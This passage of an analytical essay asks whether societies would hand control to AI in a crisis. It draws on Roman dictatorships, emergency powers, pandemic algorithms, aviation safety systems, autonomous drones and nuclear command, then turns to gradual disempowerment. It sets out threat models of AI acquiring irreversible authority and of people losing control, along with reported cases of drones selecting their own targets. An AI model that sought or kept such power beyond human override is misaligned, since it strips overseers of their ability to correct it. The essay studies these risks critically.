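Historians disagree about the other famous safeguard, a six-month limit. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* gives it as an example of emergency power that expires automatically, but Wilson doubts that it was a firm rule. Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Dictator* (2022), a review of his book, explains that some dictators stayed longer and the custom of resigning as soon as the task was done probably replaced any fixed term. Whatever the rule was, only one dictator in 66 cases tried to stay in office beyond his mandate.

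Wilson thinks dictators obeyed because they were isolated and had no loyal army, though his reviewer finds this debatable. The consuls also stayed in office under the dictator, so Rome always had an ordinary government to go back to.

The office then fell out of use for about 120 years. Sulla revived it in 82 BC, after his army won a civil war. His task of writing laws and reorganising the state was so broad that only he could say when he had finished, but he resigned within about three years. Julius Caesar held the office for 11 days in 49 BC, then for about a year, and then received a ten-year term. In early 44 BC, he became dictator with no end date, and his enemies killed him within weeks. Mark Antony then abolished the dictatorship.

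Sulla and Caesar gained power because each already had an army that nobody in Rome could resist, not because frightened citizens wanted a rescuer. Only the earlier dictatorships resemble a voluntary transfer, and those nearly always ended within their six-month limit. But they were safe partly because the dictator was weaker than the rest of Rome combined. An AI that ran the police and the power grid would, like Caesar, be too strong to resist, and a six-month legal limit would do little to stop it.

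### Letting an outsider take the blame

Modern democracies sometimes appoint a technocrat as prime minister, someone who belongs to no party and is often an economist. Wratil and Pastorella (2018), in *Dodging the bullet*, analysed 469 government formations in 29 European democracies between 1977 and 2013. They found that recessions and political scandals were major drivers of technocrat-led governments. Neither a divided or polarised party system nor a powerful president had an independent effect.

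Wratil and Pastorella explain this by what parties stand to lose. Governing in a bad recession means cutting pensions and raising taxes, which loses votes, and having little money for the policies a party wants. A party that could have had the prime minister's job may then prefer to let an outsider take the blame.

During the euro debt crisis, Italy handed power to an economist, Mario Monti. He became prime minister in November 2011, four days after Silvio Berlusconi resigned. Parliament could still dismiss him, and when Berlusconi's party withdrew its support a year later, he announced he would step down.

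This is probably the closest political precedent for the motive behind a handover, because the politicians gave up power they could have kept. An AI might suit them even better than an economist, since it would have no political ambitions. But parties are willing to give up the top job because they expect to win it back at the next election, and after an irreversible handover they could never win it back.

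Technocratic governments are also rare, even though recessions are common. *When are technocratic cabinets formed?* reports that Wratil and Pastorella found 25 among 469 government formations, or about 5%. Parties usually kept governing during recessions and took the blame themselves.

### Who gains from emergency powers

Emergency powers usually benefit the people who are already in charge. In 2017, 81% of constitutions with emergency provisions let the head of state declare an emergency, up from 59% in 1950. Leaders generally gain power by declaring an emergency, but they would lose it by handing control to an AI. The history of emergency government therefore shows that frightened societies accept concentrated power, but not that their leaders give power away. A president facing a catastrophe seems more likely to use an AI to extend their own authority than to step down and let it govern.

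Governments use these powers often. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, count at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. They find that governments declare more of them where declaring one costs less, for example because fewer people have to agree. "The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions", a chapter of the same book, covers 351 past and present constitutions and shows how many contain Roman-style safeguards:

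- 56% of those with emergency provisions in 2017 required somebody else to approve the declaration, up from 44% in 1950.
- About 36% set a time limit and let the legislature decide on any extension, up from just under 19% in 1979.
- 15% explicitly stopped the government from dissolving the legislature during the emergency, up from about 4% in 1979.

The chapter also describes the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator", in which each extension of an emergency would need a larger majority in parliament than the last. If the first extension needed 51% of the votes and a later one needed 80%, a fifth of the members could end the emergency by refusing to renew it. The same rule could apply to an AI's emergency authority, as long as the AI still depended on parliament's permission.

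Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali's *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identified 115 unlawful emergencies among 853 declarations, or about 13%. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own constitutions, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. During the pandemic, however, Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Covid and the Constitution* (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that the risk was higher in countries with a stronger rule of law. One possible reason is that some autocrats face few legal limits that they could break.

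These powers don't clearly save lives, either. *Emergencies* (2021), a study of natural disasters, found that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in a disaster of a given severity. The researchers hadn't expected this, and it doesn't prove that the powers cause deaths, since countries with powerful presidents may also have worse hospitals or weaker buildings. But it counts against the assumption that concentrating authority saves people, which the case for handing control to AI shares.

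Many governments returned their pandemic powers, or at least stopped using them. International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022) counted as many as 93 states of emergency in March 2020 and an average of 51 during later waves. Governments may have given up less power than that drop suggests, because they can get similar powers through ordinary laws. The Israel Democracy Institute found leaders doing this in a study of five formerly stable democracies that became much more autocratic.

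Hungary shows how one state of emergency can follow another. On 30 March 2020, parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely, according to *Pandemic Backsliding*, a briefing from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy. Parliament ended this power in June, but the government obtained new emergency powers later that year. In 2022, it declared another emergency because of the war in Ukraine.

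### Symptom or cause

Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 in *Autocratization by Decree* and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59% for the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate depends quite a lot on the analysis.

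Lührmann and Rooney explained how they reached the 59% figure in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). Using V-Dem's ratings, which draw on more than 3,000 experts, they found 54 cases in which democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. They then compared years with and without a state of emergency, adjusting for economic development, inequality and other factors.

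"75% more likely" describes a relative increase in risk, so democratic erosion can still be rare during emergencies. If a democracy had a 2% chance of eroding in an ordinary year (an invented figure), its chance in a year with an emergency would be 3.5%.

The link could also run the other way. A leader who already wants to weaken democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency, so the declaration may be one of his methods rather than the reason he turned against democracy. Lührmann and Rooney's 2019 paper allows for this by comparing an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of an illness but may also make it worse.

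A third factor could lead to both a state of emergency and a crackdown. After a failed coup in Turkey in 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency, and his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. The coup attempt might have led to a crackdown even without emergency powers, although the power to issue decrees surely made it easier. Adjusting for income and inequality doesn't rule out such a factor.

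### Storms and island governments

Storms are a better test because no leader can cause one. In *Storm Autocracies*, Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022) studied island countries between 1950 and 2020. They chose islands because a big storm can hit almost the whole country at once. Of the 47 countries in their data, 35 had at least one severe storm and 12 had none. Their main analysis left out very large islands, such as Australia, and very small ones.

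They measured democracy on the Polity2 scale, which runs from −10 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy), and used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose one island's score falls by 1 point in the year after a storm, while the scores of similar islands without a storm fall by 0.3. The method attributes the remaining 0.7 to the storm. In simplified form, their model is:

score this year = country's usual level + country's own trend + changes shared by all countries that year + *d* × storm last year + income and trade + chance

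Here *d* is the effect of a storm. Rahman and colleagues estimated it at −0.689, so a severe storm lowered the next year's score by about 0.7 points, or 3.45% of the 20-point range. They repeated the analysis with an index based on wind speed, air pressure and the length of the storm's path over land, and found an average fall of 4.25%.

The disaster database behind the first analysis can include a storm because a government declared an emergency, so leaders who were looking for an excuse might have had more storms on record. The second analysis avoids this problem by using wind speed, which leaders couldn't change.

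Islands' scores also barely changed before the storms and declined visibly for a few years afterwards, as we would expect if storms caused the change. In coastal countries with land borders, the estimated effect of a severe storm was almost exactly zero. Rahman and colleagues think this is because storms there usually miss most of the population. If so, a disaster that hits everyone at once may do more political damage than a local one.

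They explain the result with a simple game. After a storm, the government decides whether to provide relief and whether to become more autocratic, and the citizens then decide whether to revolt. Citizens who have received food and shelter have less reason to revolt, so the government can provide relief and take more power at the same time. Their example is Rafael Trujillo, who had been president of the Dominican Republic for less than a month when a hurricane killed 2,000 people in 1930. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees and let him do whatever the crisis required. Trujillo organised relief quickly and kept martial law until 1934, by which time he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground.

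This resembles Hobbes's bargain on a small scale, but the study measured what governments did, not what citizens wanted. People who didn't revolt may have been grateful, exhausted or afraid of the army. The average effect is also small. A country that drops from 6 to 5.3 on the scale is still far from a dictatorship, although the average could include a few large drops like the one under Trujillo.

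### Three pandemic algorithms

Greece needed tourists in the summer of 2020 but couldn't test all of them for COVID-19, so it used a system called Eva to choose whom to test. Before arriving, travellers filled in a form stating where they were coming from, their age and their sex. Eva grouped them by these details, estimated each group's infection rate from recent test results, and assigned most of the tests to the groups that looked riskiest. It kept some tests for groups it had little data on, because it couldn't detect a new outbreak among people who weren't being tested. Eva then used the new results to update its estimates.

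Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues, who built Eva, reported in 2021 that it had found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found. This was an estimate, because Greece didn't run a separate random testing programme for comparison. Greek officials still set the border rules, including which countries' travellers needed a negative test before leaving home. They could also ignore Eva or switch it off and go back to random testing. Eva relied on the arrival form, which Greece abolished in March 2022, and it was no longer needed once the border controls ended. People also had little reason to oppose Eva, because the worst it usually meant for a traveller was a swab test.

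China's health codes restricted people much more. Hangzhou introduced one in February 2020, and other cities quickly followed. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code based on travel, contacts and health information. A green code let someone enter shops, trains and offices, and a red one could require two weeks of quarantine. People could ask the authorities to correct a mistake, but they often didn't know why their code had changed.

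Officials could override the codes but the public could not, and in June 2022 some officials abused that power. They turned the codes red for more than 1,300 people who were trying to get their savings out of troubled rural banks in Henan province, which stopped many of them from travelling to protest. The authorities later punished five officials.

In May 2020, Hangzhou had also proposed making its code permanent and scoring residents on their sleep, drinking and exercise, which drew angry comments online. The codes lasted until December 2022, when the central government dropped its "zero-COVID" policy of stopping every outbreak and ended most of the checks. Protests in several cities, the cost to the economy and a variant that spread too fast to contain probably contributed to the decision.

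England dropped its exam algorithm after street protests by students, four days after they received their grades. With exams cancelled, teachers had predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in every subject. For most classes, the regulator, Ofqual, then used the ranking and the school's past results to decide the grades. A brilliant student at a school where nobody had recently got an A* was therefore unlikely to get one. About 39% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had predicted.

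Individual students had only a slow appeals process, but ministers and Ofqual could withdraw the results. The grades came out on 13 August 2020, and the government abandoned them on 17 August. Students instead received the higher of their teachers' prediction and the algorithm's grade. The government cancelled exams again in 2021 but relied on teachers' judgements, and ordinary exams returned in 2022.

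The reversal sharply raised the share of top grades and left some universities with more students than places. The government could act within days because it already had the teachers' predictions. Without them, it would have had to defend the algorithm or leave several hundred thousand young people without grades.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania gave an AI a minister's title without facing a catastrophe. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a chatbot that had been helping people use government services online, as the minister for public procurement. He said it would make public tenders "100% corruption-free", arguing that companies can't bribe or threaten a machine. He didn't claim that anyone's survival depended on it.

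Diella has much less legal power than its title suggests. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person remained answerable for it. The decree gave Diella no authority that Rama couldn't take back. Rama said Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders, but the government didn't explain what human oversight there would be.

In October 2025, Rama announced that Diella would have 83 "children", AI assistants that would take notes for and advise his party's members of parliament. In December, prosecutors placed the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegation concerned people at the agency, not Diella's decisions. But it exposed the weakness in Rama's argument, since using a machine that can't be bribed doesn't stop anyone from trying to bribe the people who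 build and run it.

### What predicts the return of power

| Transfer | How fast it happened | Who could end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Roman dictators | Often overnight | The dictator, under pressure from other Romans | Nearly all left on time |
| Caesar | Five years, in stages | Caesar | His enemies killed him |
| Monti's government | Four days | Parliament | He stepped down after losing support |
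| Eva | A few months | Greek officials | It lost its purpose when border controls ended |
| China's health codes | A few weeks | Chinese officials | The checks lasted almost three years |
| England's exam grades | One morning | Ministers and the regulator | Withdrawn after four days |
| Diella | A few days | The prime minister | It had not received final authority |

A few cases can't establish a general rule, but the speed of a handover seems to be a poor guide to whether power is returned. Rome appointed its early dictators very quickly and they gave up power, while Caesar gained his over several years and kept it until his death. It matters more whether someone other than the recipient can end the arrangement and has a reason to. The Italian parties wanted their jobs back, and English ministers had to face furious parents. Chinese officials had less reason to give up the health codes,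 because they found them useful and the people harmed by the codes couldn't vote the officials out.

Even a change of leader may not bring back the old rules. In their Good Authority article, Lührmann and Rooney warn that an opposition that defeats an autocrat has less incentive to restore them while it is trying to secure its own position. Similarly, an opposition might campaign against an AI that the government used to monitor citizens, then keep it after taking power because it is convenient.

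None of the governments in the table gave an algorithm final authority over anything broad, even though the pandemic was killing people and they had plenty of emergency powers. They let algorithms sort people and apply rules but kept the power to change the rules. This counts somewhat against the prediction, but the algorithms of 2020 could not have run a country, and most governments didn't believe their societies would perish.

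Having a fallback also seems to matter when a government wants to take power back. Rome could return to its consuls, Greece to random testing, and England to its teachers' predictions. If an AI rationed a country's food for ten years, the country would gradually lose its fallback as the officials who knew how to do the job retired. To be able to take the job back, the government would have to keep paying and training people to do work that the AI was already doing, and that expense would be easy to cut once the crisis had passed.

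## Automated systems that act when people would die

Aviation gives machines priority over people in a few situations where waiting for a person could be fatal, and armies are starting to do the same. A pilot about to hit a mountain has a second or two to react, whereas ministers who disliked an algorithm's results during the pandemic had days to replace it. The aviation and military cases are better evidence than laboratory experiments of what people will let a machine do when lives depend on it, because the danger is real.

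### Two crews, two instructions

Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a US government review of a collision in 2002, describes what happens at high altitude if two planes get too close:

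1. With 48 seconds left, an alert draws each crew's attention to the other plane. They should look for it but not manoeuvre yet.
2. With 35 seconds left, the two TCAS units coordinate, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.
3. Each crew should respond at once and reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds.
4. If the planes are still too close, TCAS strengthens or reverses the instructions.

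On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller on duty in Zurich kept moving between two radar screens ten feet apart to handle a late arrival. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and his telephones, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

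The Zurich controller noticed the problem late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian copilot pointed out the contradiction. "He is guiding us down," the commander replied, referring to the controller. The DHL crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended. They collided 36 seconds after the conflicting instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

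Both crews followed their training. The Russian plane's manual ranked the controller above TCAS, and the manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control. The DHL crew had learned to follow TCAS whatever a controller said.

The planes collided because the DHL crew followed TCAS while the Russian crew followed the air traffic controller. If both crews had followed TCAS, the planes would have missed each other. They would probably also have missed if neither crew had, because the collision happened at 34,890 feet, and the DHL plane would have been about 1,100 feet above the Russian one if it had stayed level.

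FlightGlobal reported that German investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, and never manoeuvre the opposite way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for air travel, adopted stronger rules to this effect in March 2003, effective that November. Pilots may disregard a TCAS instruction only if following it would endanger the aircraft.

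Überlingen shows that an override does not always make a machine safer. The Russian crew overrode TCAS, with terrible results. But ICAO gave TCAS priority over only one decision, whether to climb or descend, for well under a minute. The pilots still fly the plane, and the controller takes over again once the planes are clear. Engineers also changed TCAS because pilots sometimes manoeuvre the wrong way despite the rules. A version published in 2008 can reverse its instructions in more situations.

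### A fighter that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in the F-16 goes further than TCAS because it flies the plane. Hard turns can make a pilot faint or lose track of which way is up, and the warnings that earlier systems gave were no use to an unconscious pilot. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happened when pilots flew undamaged planes into the ground.

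Auto GCAS, as Thuloweit describes in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, continuously predicts the plane's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the system rolls the plane upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the plane is clear, then returns control to the pilot.

In May 2016, a trainee with the call sign Ocho fainted during a turn over the south-western United States. Auto GCAS rolled his plane upright while his instructor shouted "recover" over the radio. Ocho woke, saw the ground coming towards him fast, and pulled up harder.

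Auto GCAS begins its recovery when only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* by Koltai, Ho and colleagues. To find that limit, test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they felt they had to, and rated their anxiety. The engineers wanted the system to act later than a competent pilot would, so that it would never interrupt one. They therefore ranked doing no harm first, not getting in the pilot's way second and avoiding a collision third, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) report in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*.

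A pilot can turn Auto GCAS off before it acts and can end a recovery at any time, according to DefenceTalk. If the pilot is unconscious, nobody can stop it in time, which puts it on the fourth rung of the ladder for a few seconds.

The latest official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's figure is 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a single failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the tests resembled real emergencies, we can calculate how reliable that makes it. For a failure rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is

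(1 − *p*)^1,670

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.18%. So the testers could be 95% confident that the system would fail less than about once in 560 recoveries.

Pilots didn't welcome the system at first, even though it could save their lives. Some people in the Air Force believed that these crashes weeded out weak pilots. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said they came to trust the system because it didn't give false alarms, it worked in testing, and it used the same pull-up they had learned. The danger of death had been there all along, but the testing persuaded them. In the staged fire, by contrast, people followed a robot they had just seen fail.

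### When there are too many missiles

Missile defense is harder to automate safely than avoiding the ground, because the target might be friendly. A person with 90 seconds to stop one missile can look at the screen and decide, but if 20 arrive together, that leaves 4.5 seconds for each. An army expecting large attacks therefore has a good reason to let a machine choose.

The American Patriot system worked this way in Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that it was "largely automatic" and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage. But the crews also fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

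A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The system had classified the jet as an Iraqi missile that homes in on radar, and the newly trained operators fired on it from 25 kilometres away, according to FlightGlobal. They were cut off from other units because their communications equipment was still on its way to the region. A Patriot battery later locked on to an American F-16. Soon afterwards, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy jet and killed its pilot, as SpaceNews recounted.

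A very accurate Patriot system could still attack friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the 30 days of fighting, so Patriot crews attacked roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. But the crews had only nine enemy missiles to engage, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. In a war with as many missiles as friendly flights, the same error rate would make mistakes a tiny share of all engagements. The army had set up Patriot for that kind of war, but used it in one with far more friendly flights than missiles.

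After the Patriot deaths, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing had already advised crews to run the system manually. ICAO responded to Überlingen in the opposite way, by moving authority from people to a machine.

People don't necessarily do better than automated systems. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence, examines the Patriot deaths and three airliners that crews shot down by mistake, in 1988, 2014 and 2020. A person decided to fire on each airliner. An operator can be only nominally in charge if the screen is her sole source of information and she has seconds to act. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a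 "moral crumple zone", because the person takes the blame when the whole system fails.

A more recent example suggests that 90 seconds can be enough for people to decide. Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the United Arab Emirates' National Operations Center, told a panel in May 2026 that his teams often had only that long to respond to missile and drone threats. Technology supports the process, he said, "but people make the call." Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026) also reports an example from the panel in which operators delayed an interception because civilians were below.

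An official has a reason to say that people were in charge, and Al Dhaheri didn't explain how much of the work computers had done before anyone decided. Still, delaying an interception to protect people on the ground suggests that the operators did more than approve whatever appeared on the screen. Al Dhaheri was happy to automate responses to routine problems such as power cuts.

### Drones that lose their operators

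Ukraine is probably the best current example of a society under existential pressure delegating to machines. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, often just before the drone reaches its target, so the operator can no longer steer it. Ukraine delegates for this practical reason rather than because it believes AI has better judgement.

Many Ukrainian drones therefore use "target lock". The operator marks a target on the camera image, and the software keeps steering towards it even if the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said one model that connects through Starlink satellites can lose contact when it dives steeply. Ukraine also has the smaller army, and officials hope that one person will eventually be able to run many drones, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль* (2026), which relays a Business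 Insider report.

Ukraine said that when it struck Russian air bases in June 2025, drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected a target. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (June 2026) relayed a New Scientist report that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. The manufacturer that supplied the technology said this was a test and that the technology had not been put into wider use.

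Russia appears to have given drones similar autonomy. In July 2026, a small drone killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student, near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that its operators had sent it to the area and that it had then selected its own target, most likely some propane tanks. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that the recovered drones had an onboard computer and no communication antennas. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) adds that the object-recognition code was unencrypted. The investigators are on one side of the war, but it is hard to explain why a drone would have no antenna if someone was meant to steer it.

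Ukrainian officials insist that people remain in charge. Oleksandr Balanutsa, the ambassador to the UAE and a former deputy defence minister, said on the same panel as Al Dhaheri that AI can advise but "cannot be the one making decisions". If it recommends a wrong decision, he said, "the responsibility lies with the person who presses the button." Zhluktenko said that current battlefield systems have a person in the control loop to a considerable extent.

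Both statements can be true and still leave open how much the operator decided. With target lock, a person has chosen which truck the drone will hit. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators seem to have chosen only a neighbourhood. Someone pressed a button in both cases, but the second person knew much less about what would happen next. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* gave this uncertainty as a reason to keep operators involved, since an error during a 200-kilometre flight alone could make a drone a danger to friendly forces or civilians.

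Drones are becoming more autonomous. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports growing use of AI-guided drones, which may make jamming less effective. The pressure of the war has made both armies more willing to let a weapon act without an override, but each drone's authority lasts for only one flight.

### Nuclear command

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of whether people would hand over control, because a government may have only minutes to respond to an attack that could destroy it. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system to respond to such an attack, called Perimeter and nicknamed "Dead Hand". Most public knowledge of it comes from retired officers, such as the missile-force colonel Valery Yarynich, so some details are uncertain.

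By these accounts, Soviet leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system had lost contact with the military command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining nuclear missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

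Perimeter could give leaders more time to judge whether an attack was real. Without it, a leader who feared that an attack would kill him before he could retaliate might launch on the first warning, even a doubtful one. If he trusted Perimeter to ensure retaliation, he could wait for confirmation.

Waiting mattered because warnings could be wrong. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the Soviet military feared retaliation because it had shot down a civilian airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Oko then reported four more launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them the alarm was false.

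He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches. Petrov later said that he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that Oko was new, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches. A programmer could have included those checks in an automated system, but only by thinking of them in advance.

Petrov's job was to report the warning, not to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted it themselves. His decision is still a good argument against launching automatically on a warning. It is a weaker argument against a system like Perimeter, which also required explosions on the ground, so a false satellite warning alone would not have set it off.

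In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, called for an American equivalent in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to decide, and proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and carry out responses chosen beforehand. Jack Shanahan, the general who then led the Pentagon's AI centre, was enthusiastic about military AI but said nuclear command was the one area where he would hold back.

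The US and Chinese governments have taken the same position as Shanahan. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. The joint statement is not a treaty, and neither country can check that the other is complying. It also doesn't stop either country from using AI to detect an attack or recommend a response, which could leave a president to make the final decision with very little independent information.

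### Scope, time and testing

| System | What it decides | For how long | Testing record | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Whether a crew should climb or descend | Under a minute | Flight trials and decades of airline use | The pilots, though the rules nearly always forbid it |
| Auto GCAS | When to pull up | Seconds | 1,670 recoveries without a failure | The pilot, if conscious |
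| Patriot in 2003 | Which objects are threats | Seconds or minutes for each target | Exercises that had already exposed poor identification of friendly aircraft | The crew |
| Drones with target lock | How to reach a target that a person has chosen | The end of one flight | Use in combat | Nobody once the link fails |
| Perimeter | Whether launch authority passes to the bunker crew | Minutes, with permanent results | No full test is possible | The bunker crew |

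A defender of the prediction could argue that in several of these cases, people let a machine act without their approval once their lives depended on it, and that an AI governing a starving country would be doing the same in response to a larger danger. Auto GCAS and the drones support the first part of that argument. People will give up an override when they can't use it anyway, because they are unconscious or the radio is dead.

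That reason doesn't apply well to government, because even a country with six weeks of food has time to reject an AI's plan. The engineers could also define success exactly for Auto GCAS, as missing the ground without interrupting the pilot. Nobody could define it so precisely for an AI that had to decide who gets food, who pays for it and how much freedom people keep.

Auto GCAS, like the airbag, has been tested more thoroughly than a handover of control to AI could be. Balanutsa, drawing on Ukraine's experience, said that "during a crisis, you don't have time to test systems," so AI has to be in place beforehand. A government could rehearse using AI for food deliveries or evacuations, but it could not rehearse decades of irreversible rule.

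Nuclear command is the clearest evidence against the prediction that people would hand control to AI to survive. Soviet planners feared annihilation and would have had little time to respond to an attack, yet they left the final decision to people. They may have done so mainly because they distrusted the sensors and computers of the 1980s. If so, better machines could weaken this evidence.

The success of automated safety systems in aviation has led engineers to extend them to more dangers, one at a time, while pilots still choose where to fly. After Auto GCAS, which steers fighters away from the ground, Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a system that steers them away from each other, and tested the two together.

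## Handing over control gradually or through competition

Aviation gave machines authority over one danger at a time, each time for a good reason. A whole society could gradually lose control to AI in much the same way. This drift is the main alternative to the prediction that people would voluntarily hand over control to survive a catastrophe. If drift is more likely, people will probably lose control without ever choosing to give it up, whether or not a catastrophe occurs.

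### Neither a gift nor a seizure

The best-known statement of this view comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist called the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. The Washington Post published his manifesto in 1995 after he offered to stop the bombings if it appeared. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later quoted a passage from it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, read it before learning who had written it. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but admits that he saw "some merit in the reasoning" of this one passage. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), which argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, also quotes the passage.

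In the passage, Kaczynski supposes that computers can do everything better than people. He expects readers to object that nobody would be foolish enough to give machines all the power. He agrees that people wouldn't hand it over voluntarily, and he doesn't think the machines would seize it either. Instead, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, while society becomes too complicated for people to make the decisions that keep it running. By then they have "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions," because turning the machines off "would amount to suicide."

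The prediction begins with fear of death, but the people in Kaczynski's story give up control while they are safe and comfortable. The threat of death only stops them from taking it back.

Someone can accept this reasoning without accepting his conclusion that industrial society should be destroyed. Destroying it would itself kill enormous numbers of people. The reasoning is also incomplete, because a country that still had a fallback could take back one kind of decision at a time, as England did with its exam grades, even if turning every machine off at once would be suicidal.

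### Institutions that need people

The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler thought people might not do badly as the servants of machines. According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), he reasoned that machines would probably take good care of people as long as they needed people to maintain and reproduce them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the institutions people live under now.

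They argue that people influence these institutions in two ways. People do so deliberately when they vote, strike and choose what to buy. They also have influence because governments and companies can't function without their work, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. A government needs taxpayers to fund it, officials to run it and soldiers to follow its orders, and even a dictator has to worry that the soldiers will refuse.

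AI could remove companies' and governments' need for human workers. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their pay, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed the streets with machines would lose little by ignoring a general strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and tends to be less responsive to its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes.

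People might not notice for a long time that they are losing control. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to write new laws and explain existing ones. Absolute disempowerment, if it happens, comes later, when people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

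One remedy is to tax the machines and give people the money. According to Joy, the roboticist Hans Moravec thought that governments could support people comfortably this way, perhaps for a long while. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens whose whole income comes from the state lose their economic leverage over it and become dependent on it.

Pensioners are a good reason to doubt that institutions look after people only because they need people's work. Most pensioners do little paid work and cost the state a lot of money, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway also remains a democracy despite its great oil wealth. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still need their children's work, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Both points are true, but they also suggest that well-established voting rights can last for decades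 after a government finds another source of money.

Another objection is that if AI systems did what their users wanted, people could tell them to protect human influence. But a company's AI would follow the company's instructions, and a ministry's AI would follow the ministry's. Each could work perfectly while ordinary voters lost influence, because nobody had told it to protect them. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept the objection, since they suggest giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

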